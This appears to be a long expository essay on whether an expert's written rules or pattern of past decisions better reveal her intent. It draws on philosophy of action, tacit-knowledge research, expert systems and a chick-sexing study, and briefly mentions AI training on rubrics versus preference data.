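# Whether an expert's stated rationale or revealed choices should count as their intent

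## Two records of an expert's judgement and what intent could mean

An expert who makes decisions for a living usually leaves two records of how they decide. The stated rationale is the expert's own explanation, given as general rules or as reasons for single decisions. The revealed choices are the decisions themselves and any pattern in them. The two often conflict. Anyone who has to reproduce the expert's judgement, such as a deputy standing in for a month or a programmer building an advisory program, must then decide which record is better evidence of the expert's intent, meaning what the expert is trying to achieve or would stand by.

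Suppose an editor runs a quarterly of short stories for adults who are learning English. Before her first issue, she writes a one-page guide for the assistants who screen submissions. Under the guide, a story should have no more than 3,000 words, use one narrator and tell events in chronological order. Over two years she reads 400 submissions and accepts 64, eleven of which break the guide. Most of the eleven are too long, and a few tell events out of order. Then she goes on leave, and an assistant has to fill the next issue. He can apply her guide or try to pick the stories she would have picked, and the two methods would lead him to opposite decisions on some submissions.

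### Two models of one person

Turning each record into a model makes the comparison exact. A model here is any procedure that takes a description of a case and predicts the decision. Both models must use the same description, so the builder starts by listing cues, the pieces of information about a case that a judge may use. For the editor, these might be word count, number of narrators, order of events, and perhaps whether the writer has published before.

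A rule-derived model uses only the expert's stated rules. For the editor, it could apply three tests and reject any story that fails one. Even a guide this short leaves gaps that the builder must fill, such as whether a story of 3,040 words fails or whether a single paragraph of memory puts events out of order. And if the three rules are only minimum conditions, the assistant can't use them to choose which of fifty passing stories should get the eight places in the issue. The builder should put such questions to the editor, because answering them from her past picks would make the model depend on her choices as well as her stated rules.

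A choice-derived model ignores the guide. The builder codes each past submission on the list of cues, notes whether the editor took it, and fits a formula to the results. A common formula for yes-or-no decisions is logistic regression, which gives every story a score,

s = b₀ + b₁ × (thousands of words) + b₂ × (events out of order) + b₃ × (published before),

and converts the score into a probability of acceptance, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The order of events and the writer's record each count as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A computer finds the values of b under which the editor's actual decisions come out most probable. Those values are the fitted weights, and they can differ a good deal from the stated weights, the importance that the editor herself would give to each cue. If b₂ came out strongly negative and b₁ near zero, broken chronology would have counted heavily against a story and length hardly at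 all. With enough cues a formula can reproduce 400 decisions simply by memorising them, so the builder holds some decisions back and checks the predictions against those.

Where real cases are too few or too alike, researchers can write their own. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use of treatments?*, the protocol for a study of doctors, describes this method. Researchers vary the cues systematically across the written cases, fit a linear regression to the doctor's judgements, and read the relative importance of each cue from the weights. The protocol cautions that such a regression will predict the judgements accurately but does not necessarily indicate what the physician was thinking at the time.

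Both models then run on the same new cases, and any case on which they disagree is a divergence. The divergences deserve more attention than the overall agreement rate. Two models of the editor could agree on 90 out of 100 stories because nearly all of the 90 are plainly unsuitable, and the other ten would then be the informative cases.

In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983) built both kinds of model for one task. Their program diagnosed 17 common diseases from 41 descriptors, such as the month and the colour of the seeds, chosen so that a grower could report them without a microscope. One set of rules came from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they diagnose. A learning program derived the other set from a few hundred diagnoses by plant pathologists.

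The results look very different. The learned rule for purple seed stain has two alternative profiles, and the shorter one requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. It leaves out the colour purple, so a pathologist would be unlikely to explain the disease to a student that way. Presumably those three signs were enough to separate the disease from the other sixteen in the examples.

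The pathologists' descriptions needed a more elaborate notation. For downy mildew, the pathologists treated some signs as important and others as merely confirmatory, and mouldy seeds mattered only in September or October. To make this computable, Michalski and colleagues gave the important signs 80 per cent of the weight and the confirmatory signs 20 per cent, and averaged within each group. In their worked example, six of the seven important conditions and one of the two confirmatory conditions held, so the score was 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79. The important condition that failed was mildew on the underside of the leaves. According to the article, a plant that lacks any of the important symptoms probably does not have downy mildew. Yet 0.79 exceeds the 0.65 that the program required to offer a diagnosis, though a rival disease could still score higher. The researchers had assumed the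 80–20 split and found the threshold by experiment, so even this rule-derived model contained numbers that did not come from the experts' descriptions.

A model that uses written criteria is not necessarily rule-derived. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used criteria in plain English to predict real decisions, including editors' choices of articles for news homepages. But algorithms proposed and selected those criteria largely for how well they predicted the decisions. Such a list describes a pattern in the choices, and the editors might not recognise the criteria as their own.

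### Four sources of divergence

Noise is variation in an expert's decisions on the same or equivalent cases that reflects no reason. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who decides differently in the morning and in the afternoon. Bias is a systematic influence on decisions that the expert would reject on learning of it, such as the editor's preference for writers from her home town. Tacit skill is the ability to tell cases apart reliably, in a way that serves the expert's aim, without being able to explain how. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses who detected infections in newborns before the blood tests did and could not at first say how. An unstated exception is a limit on a rule that the expert had not thought to mention but would state once shown the case. For example, the editor might say at once that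 her word limit was never meant for long stories in very short sentences.

All four can look the same in the editor's files, where each is a story that was accepted despite breaking the guide. Telling them apart takes further evidence, such as whether she makes the same choice when she sees the story again.

### Three meanings of intent

Knowing why the two records differ would still leave open what the assistant is looking for when he asks what the editor intended.

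He may want to know the mental state that caused a decision. That is a fact about the past, and the editor can be wrong about it. For example, she might have accepted one of the eleven, a 4,500-word story told backwards, because the narrator sounded like her late brother, without realizing it.

He may instead want the policy she would endorse if she had the facts and time to think. When told about the brother, she says he should not have influenced her judgement. But she defends the backward chronology because she thinks learners should meet stories told in any order, provided each scene is clear in itself, and she wishes she had put that in the guide.

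He may instead want the aim her role gives her. The publisher hired her to find stories that learners will finish, and reader surveys show that most of them give up on anything told out of order. The editor has seen the surveys and hasn't changed her mind, because she would rather challenge her readers than keep them. Her considered policy conflicts with the aim of her job, and more information won't resolve the conflict.

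Depending on what counts as the editor's intent, the assistant could accept either of two new submissions, or neither, and claim to be following it. The first is a story about a lighthouse, with a narrator who sounds like the brother and a chronology that nobody could follow. What moved the editor before would lead her to take it, but her considered policy and the aim of the job both count against it. The second is a story about a bakery that runs backwards in clear scenes, with a narrator who sounds like no one she knows. Her considered policy favours it, but what moved her before gives her no push towards it, and the aim of the job rules it out.

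Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things that a machine acting on one person's behalf might follow: the person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. The editor's guide corresponds roughly to instructions, and her picks to revealed preferences. Informed preferences, which are what the person would want if rational and informed, are close to the policy she would endorse on reflection. Gabriel also points out that a clear intention can still be misinformed or irrational, so knowing what the editor intended would not by itself tell the assistant what to do.

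On the role's aim, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a system which serves someone only in a particular task or role should follow the standards appropriate to that role, not the individual's preferences. The paper also raises a difficulty for the reflective reading. People's values sometimes change through drift or by choice, without their learning anything, and then neither the old values nor the new ones are better informed. An editor whose taste changed over two years might sincerely endorse one policy at the start and a different one at the end.

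### Expert judgement and personal preference

Much of the theory of revealed preference concerns people choosing for themselves. A man who says he prefers tea but always orders coffee is choosing his own drink by his own standard. But an expert acts for other people, under standards that she did not invent and cannot waive when she likes.

Character Lab's *Judgment Endnotes* place a matter of judgement between fact and opinion. Nobody knows the correct answer, but there is reason to expect that one exists and that qualified people will disagree only within limits. Diagnosis fits this description well, unlike ordering in a restaurant, where two diners can choose different dishes without either making a mistake. Olivier Sibony said in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly that when two doctors reach different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong.

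One person can hold a preference and a professional judgement about the same object. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* uses the term "goodness-of-a-kind" for judgements of how good something is as an instance of its type, such as a story for learners or an answer that follows instructions. An editor may love a story and still turn it down. Her decisions at work are therefore poor evidence of her private taste, and if her taste does influence them, she may well regard that as a bias.

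Unlike a personal preference, an expert's judgement can be checked against outcomes. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler define expertise partly by superior, reproducible performance and hold that it grows from experience with immediate and accurate feedback. Kahneman and Klein report that in field settings, researchers mostly identify experts by the opinion of their peers, backed by a history of success. For example, a fire captain counts as an expert when colleagues say that a fire would not have spread as far if he had been in charge. These checks test how well an expert's decisions serve the aim of the role. A run of badly handled fires shows that the captain's decisions serve that aim poorly, but it does not show what he was thinking, and he might defend every decision.

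The strength of the check depends on the profession. A laboratory test can often show what is wrong with a soybean plant. Fiction has no such test. Spangher and colleagues, following the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, call a domain creative precisely when its experts decide what a work is worth, with no criteria fixed beforehand. The learners' magazine falls between the two, since the publisher can at least count how many readers finish a story.

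AI developers face the choice between the two records because they train on both. According to Spangher and colleagues, current models improve mainly through written principles, scoring rubrics and programs that check the output, whereas the dominant approach used to be models trained on people's choices between outputs. Suppose a company pays the same physicians to write a rubric for medical answers and to choose the better of two answers. Where the rubric and the choices disagree, training will push the system towards one, the other or a blend, even if nobody at the company has decided which should take priority.

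## The argument that considered rules carry the expert's authority

The assistant could have good reason to follow the style guide even if the editor has no idea why she accepted eleven stories that broke it. Several philosophers hold that a person who adopts a rule for herself is deciding how to act, and that she can do this without an accurate picture of how she has acted so far. If she later breaks the rule, she has still adopted it, much as someone who breaks a promise has still promised. The arguments for this view differ, and some give the assistant much stronger reason to follow the guide than others.

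### The shopper and the detective

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), describes a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might match word for word, but they differ in how a mistake should be corrected. If the man's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine, he made his mistake in the shop, and it would be absurd to fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the detective should correct his notes. The purchases should fit the shopper's list, whereas the detective's list should fit the purchases, and philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intention*).

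A model derived from the editor's choices describes what she does, so when its formula gives a low probability to a story she took, the builder adjusts the weights. Her guide sets out what she intends to choose, and an assistant who quietly rewrites it to allow the eleven stories is changing her instructions to match choices that departed from them.

Anscombe adds the condition that the mismatch must be the only mistake. A shopper who can't find shark tackle in Oxford isn't to blame, because the mistake was putting it on the list. A shopper may also change his mind while shopping. The eleven stories could include all these cases. The editor may have misread 3,900 words as 2,900, set a limit that hardly any good story could meet, or decided, with a manuscript in front of her, that the guide was wrong about flashbacks. The list example supports the assistant's siding with the guide only where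 she misread the number.

Misreading the number is a slip, which Felix (2015) defines in *Slips, Thoughts and Actions* as an error in performance that violates the agent's own governing intention. Most of an expert's departures from her rules are harder to classify. Anscombe herself thought that a description of what someone is doing often correctly describes what he intends. An editor who reads a backward story twice and then writes to accept it surely intends to accept it. Her guide then expresses a general intention and her letter a particular one, and we need a further reason to rank either above the other.

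### Why a policy might outrank a decision

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt calls desires to do things first-order desires, and defines a person's will as the one that actually moves her to act. People also have desires about their desires. When someone wants a particular desire to be her will, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. His example is a drug addict who hates his addiction. The man wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does. By siding with that desire, he makes it more truly his own. If his craving leads him to take the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him.

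When the editor accepted the story that echoed her late brother's voice, she still wanted her decision to depend on the story's value to learners. On Frankfurt's account, her acceptance shows which desire was stronger that afternoon but not what she intended, because he allows that someone may have a settled intention and do something else when a conflicting desire is stronger.

Frankfurt's other addicts illustrate a problem with reading intent from choices alone. One is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which of his desires moves him. Both take the drug whenever the craving comes, as does the man who hates his addiction, so a model fitted to their drug-taking would produce the same formula for all three. A defender of choices could answer that the unhappy addict may also seek treatment, which is a choice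 too. But it is a choice about what should govern his other choices, and reading it that way already gives it a special standing.

Gary Watson questioned the source of that standing in *Free Agency* (1975). He objected that a second-order volition is itself just a desire, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. Frankfurt had conceded that people can form such volitions capriciously and deceive themselves about them. He also saw a possible regress, in which the editor would need a third-order desire to back the second, but thought a decisive commitment ends it because the person has settled that no further question remains. Watson looked for authority instead in what a person values. A squash player who is losing badly, for example, may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet but see no value in doing it.

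Watson also noticed that a desire can affect a person's judgement, so that its object seems worthwhile only while the desire lasts. That is a practical reason to prefer a rule written in a calm moment. The editor might sincerely rate the brother story the best of the year while reading it and wonder a few days later what she had seen in it.

Christine Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tries to derive authority from the act of reflection. A person can notice an impulse and step back from it. The impulse then no longer settles what she will do, and she has to decide whether it is a reason. Calling it a reason means that it survives scrutiny, and scrutiny requires a principle that she can regard as her own law. The principle depends on her practical identity, the description under which she values herself. Korsgaard's examples include professional roles. "A psychiatrist doesn't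 violate the confidence of her patients" needs no "ought" because the norm is part of the role.

A familiar voice might give the editor a reason, as a sister, to print a story, but it doesn't give her one as the editor of a magazine for learners. Korsgaard takes a distinction between power and authority from Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century moralist. Reflection often lacks the power to control what people do, but they acknowledge its authority when they feel guilt or regret at having gone against it. A record of 64 acceptances would then measure the power of the editor's rules over her, but the assistant could learn little from it about their authority.

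Korsgaard's argument favors a rule over unexamined impulses, but not over a considered decision about a particular case. Thomas Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asked Korsgaard why the reflective self must decide anything instead of merely watching, and why it must decide on general grounds. The editor could step back from a backward story, think hard about it and endorse printing it without any rule in mind. Korsgaard holds that reasons derive from principles, so an editor who endorses one such story is committed to treating relevantly similar stories alike. But then the exception has the same backing as the guide, and perhaps more if she gave it more thought.

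Michael Bratman offers a reason to favour the standing policy. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (Bratman 2000) starts from three features of adult human agents: they reflect on their motives, they make plans and policies, and they see themselves as persisting over time. A plan made in January settles some of what a person will do in June, and when she carries it out she connects her later self with her earlier one. Followers of John Locke explain a person's identity over time by psychological connections of this sort. Bratman calls policies about which considerations to treat as reasons, and how much weight to give them, self-governing policies. Because they help to connect an agent's life over time, they have a claim to represent where she stands that a passing desire lacks, provided they do not conflict with her other self-governing policies. This partly answers Watson,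 since a policy organises an agent's life in a way that one more desire would not.

In models of experts, a self-governing policy corresponds to a stated weight that the expert has adopted as a standard. The editor might resolve, for example, to count length heavily against a story. Writers can then draft to suit her, assistants can screen submissions, and she can plan the autumn issue in spring, none of which would be possible from a single acceptance letter.

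Bratman qualifies the demand to keep a policy with a no-regret condition. Roughly, the person should expect that at the end of the plan she will not regret having stuck to it. An editor who wavers over a fine story of 4,000 words can ask whether in December she will regret having turned it down. If she expects to, she has much less reason to apply her word limit to that story. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, connects the no-regret condition with the wider problem of what makes an attitude speak for the agent.

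### Reports and commitments

Frankfurt, Korsgaard and Bratman all describe the policy an expert would endorse, which may differ from the mental state that caused any particular decision. Ordinary sentences don't clearly distinguish the two. When the editor says "I don't take stories over 3,000 words," she could be describing what she has done or announcing what she is resolved to do.

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran explains how a statement about one's own mind can be more than a description. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), he separates theoretical questions about oneself from deliberative ones. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering something that is already the case. She answers a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding. Many questions about belief are also deliberative.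 A passenger who wonders whether she believes the train will be late thinks about the train, the weather and the timetable, and hardly about herself. Moran calls this transparency, and he calls a statement reached in this way an avowal. An avowal has special authority because the passenger is settling her own view in light of the reasons, which nobody else can do for her.

The editor's sentence about 3,000 words could be a report or a commitment. If it is a report, it is a claim about what has caused her past decisions, and the long stories among her acceptances show that it is inaccurate. If it is a commitment, she is undertaking to be held to a standard. The long stories then breach that standard, or perhaps give her reason to revise it, but they do not make it false. Anscombe's work suggests that the assistant can find out which she means by asking her why. If she answers that she has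 just been through two years of back issues, she is giving evidence for a report. If she answers that learners tire after twenty minutes of reading, she is giving a reason to act, and her sentence expressed a commitment. Many experts will offer a mixture, and the assistant will have to ask again.

Experiments suggest that people often misidentify the causes of their own choices. This is a serious problem for self-reports, because their accuracy depends on what the speaker knows. If the editor can't tell whether length or voice influenced her decisions, her stated weights are guesses at her fitted weights, and a regression on her decisions will probably estimate them more accurately.

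Committing to a rule does not require that kind of access to one's motives. The editor can resolve to discount voices that remind her of her brother without a theory of why they moved her. Discovering that she had misread her own motives gives her the reason to do so. Korsgaard denies that introspection gives certain knowledge of the self, and her argument does not depend on such knowledge.

Some of the problem remains. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, grants that first-person authority holds only to the extent that a person's reasons determine her attitudes, a capacity he calls "partial, fragile, and imperfect". If the editor's resolution about length made no difference to what she accepted, it would look more like a wish than an intention. Of her 64 acceptances, 53 kept to the guide, which is some evidence that it guides her, but weak evidence if nearly all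 400 submissions kept to it anyway.

Moran also warns that people can use the language of commitment to evade facts about themselves. Suppose a colleague shows the editor that she favours writers from her home town. She cannot answer by repeating that her policy is to be fair. She has to look at her own record as an outsider would and take precautions, such as having an assistant remove addresses from the manuscripts. Moran calls this taking "external" responsibility for an attitude she does not endorse.

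### Reasons that other people can dispute

So far the case has rested on the expert's relation to herself, but experts decide things for other people, who may want to know why. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, Hinchman (2010) holds that a person's authority as a deliberator is oriented toward situations in which others can challenge her to justify herself.

If a surgeon refuses to operate on a woman and says her heart is too weak, she can dispute the fact with a newer scan, or dispute its relevance if the operation is possible under local anaesthetic. She can also ask why the surgeon operated last month on a man with a weaker heart. A model derived from the surgeon's past choices might predict the refusal perfectly and still leave her with little to argue about. From a large negative weight on age, she learns that the surgeon is less likely to operate on older patients, but not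 whether there is a good reason for this. Stated reasons also allow a litigant to appeal against a judge's grounds, and a colleague to hold a doctor to the reason she gave last week.

Another objection is that replacing the surgeon's reasons with a formula fitted to his behaviour bypasses someone who could explain himself. In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson observes that people ordinarily make demands on one another and expect a response. When someone is in the grip of a delusion, they tend to suspend those demands and treat him as a problem of understanding, management or treatment. Using the formula means treating the surgeon with the same detachment. Strawson does not think detachment is always wrong. A psychoanalyst, for example, suspends some of her ordinary reactions to a patient in order to make the suspension unnecessary. Similarly, a hospital might fit a model to its surgeons'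 refusals, look for bias and then ask the surgeons to respond to the findings.

The hospital's model also shows why the accountability argument needs evidence from choices. A patient who suspects that she was refused because of her age may need the pattern across several hundred refusals to prove it, because the stated reasons could conceal it. Defenders of rules can accept this, since the pattern counts against the surgeon only because he or his profession accepts a standard that it violates. But accountability establishes what other people may hold an expert to, not whether he was ever trying to do what he said. If he stated a rule insincerely, others may still hold him to it even though he never intended to follow it.

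### When a rule misleads

The editor wrote her guide before reading any submissions. When she asked for chronological order, she was probably thinking of confusing flashbacks and had not considered a story that runs backwards in clear scenes. A critic can fairly say that she had no intention about such a story, so the guide cannot express one.

Defenders reply that they mean considered rules, and that a rule not yet tested against hard cases is closer to a draft. When the editor sees the backward story and says she never meant to exclude it, she is using the same authority she used to write the guide. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment of rules and judgements about cases reflective equilibrium. The reply works well if the assistant can ask the editor. While she is on leave, he has to work out how she would have amended the guide, and his best evidence may be the stories she accepted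 after careful thought, in which case he would be using her choices to discover her considered rule.

Other rules are written to satisfy someone else. Suppose a hospital's lawyers draft a rule that every patient with a head injury must have a scan. Doctors recite the rule when anyone asks how they decide, but they still send children with small bumps home without one. An editor might likewise praise brevity in her guide because the publisher likes to hear it.

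Anscombe says an expression of intention can be false because the speaker is lying or because she fails to carry the intention out. Doctors who recite the lawyers' rule with no thought of following it are closer to lying. On Frankfurt's account they have no volition that the rule should move them, and on Moran's they have not made up their minds to follow it. Defenders can therefore reject the rule as evidence of intent. But an insincere rule may look exactly like a sincere one on paper. The doctors' conduct shows the difference, especially when nobody is checking, so the defenders again need the record of choices to decide which rules deserve their defence. A parent whose child was sent home may still reasonably hold the hospital to the rule it published, whatever the lawyers' motive, even if the rule is poor evidence of what the doctors were trying to do.

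A rule can also be bad even when the expert has considered it carefully and holds it sincerely. Given the reader surveys, following the editor's original guide would probably keep more readers than writing the backward stories she defends on reflection. Korsgaard says that the thinking self must try to govern well, but it may not succeed.

The defenders separate authority from wisdom, arguing that a poor policy is still the editor's policy. The publisher can argue with her or openly overrule her, but he cannot claim to be carrying out her intent when he does. Following her choices instead would not help him either, since those include the backward stories that learners abandon.

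In other work, experts' choices may serve their aim better than any rule they could write. The nurses who spotted infections in newborns would have helped fewer babies if they had acted only on signs they could name. Defenders of considered rules can still account for this case, because a nurse may decide on reflection to adopt the rule of calling the doctor whenever a baby looks wrong to her, whether or not she can say why. Anyone who follows that rule has to rely on her judgement of each baby.

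## The argument that choices hold knowledge experts cannot state

The case for choices starts from the idea that much of what experts know about achieving their aims shows in what they do and never gets into their rules. For example, an experienced nurse might tell a newly qualified one to call the doctor whenever a baby looks wrong, but that rule doesn't teach her which babies look wrong. She would learn more by working beside the experienced nurse for a month and noticing when her colleague calls the doctor.

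### Why rules need skill

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic argument in a 1945 lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle 1946). He attacked the doctrine that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some rule or truth and then acts on it. People can consider a rule well or badly, as when a chess player thinks of a maxim that doesn't suit the position. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering, the player would have to consider which maxim to consider, and so on, and could never begin. Ryle compared this to a world where nobody can get a loan because nobody has any money.

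A second regress starts once the player has the right maxim in mind, because he still has to get from the maxim to a move. If he had to know a further rule for applying maxims, he would need another rule for applying that one. Ryle imagines a clever player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes a similar point about instructions that call for a screwdriver. The reader must already know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. Since instructions for applying instructions can't go on for ever, people must exercise some skills without instructions.

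Ryle concludes that experts "cannot tell us what they know" and can only show it by working skilfully. He treats giving advice as a separate skill that requires the ability to abstract, to express and to impress. Someone could therefore excel at either editing or writing a guide to it while being poor at the other. Ryle says maxims help teach beginners, but somebody must first extract them from the work of people who can already do the job.

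He allows that one can always state, in principle if not in practice, why a skilled person tends to succeed. So his argument shows that the editor's ability doesn't consist in consulting a list, but leaves open whether someone could write a good list by studying her.

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), describes a teacher who trains a pupil to write the series that goes up by two. The pupil continues it correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. He has taken the instruction to mean "add two up to 1,000, four up to 2,000" and so on, which fits every example he has seen. The teacher can explain the rule further, but the pupil could misunderstand that explanation too.

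The editor wrote in the guide that a story should have one narrator. An assistant who receives a story in which a woman reads her grandmother's letters aloud can't tell from the guide whether the story has one narrator or two. Defining "narrator" would raise more questions. He could learn more from what the editor did with similar stories.

This doesn't make every choice consistent with the rule. Wittgenstein thought that if people could interpret any action as obeying a rule, the idea of obeying it would be empty. In his view, people show their grasp of a rule in what they call following it and breaking it in actual cases. By any ordinary way of counting, 4,500 words exceeds a limit of 3,000. His point helps the assistant with the vague parts of the guide, but most of the eleven stories that broke the guide did so by being too long.

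### The intellectualist reply

In their 2001 paper "Knowing How", Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the view, which Ryle had attacked, that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. On their analysis, as Rusu (2025) describes it in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, someone knows how to do a thing if she knows, of some relevant way of doing it, that it is a way for her to do it.

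They answer the regress by arguing that people can use knowledge without first contemplating it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Carl Ginet, a person leaving a room turns the doorknob without a thought, and so shows that she knows the door opens that way. If she doesn't have to contemplate anything before acting, no regress begins. Philosophers still disagree about whether this defeats Ryle, partly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* notes, they disagree about how to reconstruct his argument.

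One objection to this reply is that someone who watches a swimmer may know that this is a way to swim and still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that a person who can swim knows the same fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which means roughly that she grasps the way of swimming as something to do. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that this does not solve the problem. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, calls the proposal highly contested and notes that both camps have since produced alternatives.

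The assistant does not need to know whether intellectualism, the view that know-how is knowledge of truths, is correct. Suppose it is, and the nurse knows that babies who look like this are falling ill. She may still be unable to describe that look except by pointing to it. Her written rules would then leave out most of what she knows. A defender of stated rules therefore needs evidence that experts can put what they know into words.

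### How experts leave rules behind

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, called knowledge that people can't state "tacit", and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. People can recognise a face among thousands but usually can't say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he worked out a rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. A cyclist who starts to topple steers towards the side on which she is falling. For a given angle of lean, the curvature of her turn must be inversely proportional to the square of her speed, so doubling her speed quarters the curvature she needs. Few cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who learns it will still fall off.

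Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an applied mathematician at Berkeley, tried to explain how experts reach this condition. Their account, best known from *Mind over Machine* (1986), has five stages. A novice driver changes gear at the speeds his instructor gave him. An advanced beginner also goes by the sound of the engine, which he learned from examples because nobody could define it for him. A competent driver chooses a goal, such as getting there quickly, and attends to whatever bears on it. A proficient driver feels on a wet bend that she is going too fast, then works out what to do. An expert takes her foot off the accelerator without having to work it out, because she responds to how the bend resembles many she has driven before and no longer uses the novice's rules.

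To support this argument, the Dreyfuses had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

The Dreyfuses argue that an expert who is asked for her rules gives the wrong ones, because she goes back to those she learned as a beginner. The editor wrote her guide before she had read any submissions, so it may be largely what a training course taught her, and the long stories she accepted may show how far she has moved on. But the chess experiment shows only that a master can play well with little conscious calculation. A rule could still describe his play, just as Polanyi's cyclist conforms to an exact rule that she has never heard of.

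### The bottleneck in building expert systems

Programmers ran into this problem when they tried to put experts' knowledge into computers. An expert system is a program that applies such knowledge, usually written as a long list of if–then rules, to new cases. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the early work at Stanford, wrote in 1977 that acquiring the knowledge was the field's critical bottleneck.

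Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck describe a typical interview in *The Fifth Generation* (1983). The builder repeats an expert's rule back to him, and the expert replies that anyone who has seen enough patients or rocks knows it isn't really true. His knowledge then threatens to become "ten thousand special cases".

Even a rule that an expert endorses can leave out knowledge needed to apply it well. William Clancey, who studied the medical program MYCIN, discussed its rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule did not include the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason also knows to break the rule if nothing else will save the child.

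Feigenbaum thought that experts had private rules of thumb that patient interviewing could uncover. The Dreyfuses disagreed because they thought experts had stopped using rules. A compromise is to have experts correct conclusions, which they often find easier than stating rules in advance. A later technique called ripple-down rules uses this approach.

### What someone could write down

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it from being explicit. He thinks people on both sides are wrong to treat it as one thing.

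Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that an expert could put into words, at least a piece at a time, but has not. The expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the learner needs to hear. Collins found a good deal of this knowledge among scientists who were learning to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. An unstated exception to the editor's word limit would be another example.

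Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on how human bodies and brains work. Cyclists can't state this knowledge, but scientists can in principle, and Polanyi's formula for balancing is a start. Collins argues from the example of cycling on the Moon that the difficulty comes from our bodies. A bicycle would topple slowly in the weaker gravity, so a rider might have time to work out each correction.

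Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society. To ride through city traffic, a cyclist needs balance but must also know what a driver's glance means in that city. Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some future genius might explain it. In his example of a master baker, machines can do much of the work but cannot judge how much a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

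He adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the learner. A fiction editor probably relies heavily on the collective kind, for instance to sense that a joke has gone stale or that readers in another country would find a scene rude. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria missed part of people's shared preferences in every creative field they studied, and missed more where more people took part in the judgement, but they decline to call the missing part tacit knowledge.

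A model fitted to choices also misses later changes in collective knowledge. The editor's acceptances reflect the customs of the two years in which she made them. If a word becomes insulting next spring, an assistant who talks to other people will find out, but a formula fitted to her old decisions will keep recommending stories that use it.

### A minute's instruction in chick sexing

Sorting newly hatched chicks by sex is a popular example of a skill that experts cannot put into words. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that experts in many cases claim to have no idea how they decide. They say they look at a chick's rear end and see a male or a female. Hatcheries that supply egg farms need these experts because the outward differences appear only after about a month, by which time a farmer has paid to feed many cockerels that will never lay eggs.

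In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tested how much of the skill of chick sexing they could put into words. Biederman had looked at a published set of photographs on and off for almost two decades without working out how the sexes differed. The two took the pictures to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the parts that mattered. He circled a swelling about the size of a pinhead. The researchers noticed that it bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They sketched this difference, and Carlson agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

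They then showed 18 photographs, nine of each sex, to 36 students and academics with no experience of the task. Half of them spent about a minute reading a sheet of instructions on where to find the swelling and what shape to look for, round in males and pointed or flattish in females. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. The accuracy of the group without instructions fell from 59.0 to 54.1 per cent on a second attempt. The two groups came from different universities, so the comparison wasn't randomised, but their initial accuracy was almost the same.

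Five professional sexers scored 72 per cent on the same pictures. This does not mean the beginners were better sexers, because the photographs came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. The professionals, who reported accuracy above 99 per cent at work, were also used to live birds, and a sexer can press on a doubtful chick to bring out the shape of the swelling. Biederman and Shiffrar doubted that their trainees could match professionals in a hatchery, where sexers also need dexterity.

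The pattern of errors across pictures is more informative. The beginners' accuracy on individual pictures had a correlation of only 0.21 with the professionals' before the instructions and 0.82 afterwards, which suggests that both groups were then relying on much the same feature. The rule probably doesn't cover everything the professionals do, because they also spend years learning rare types in which the contrast is hard to see.

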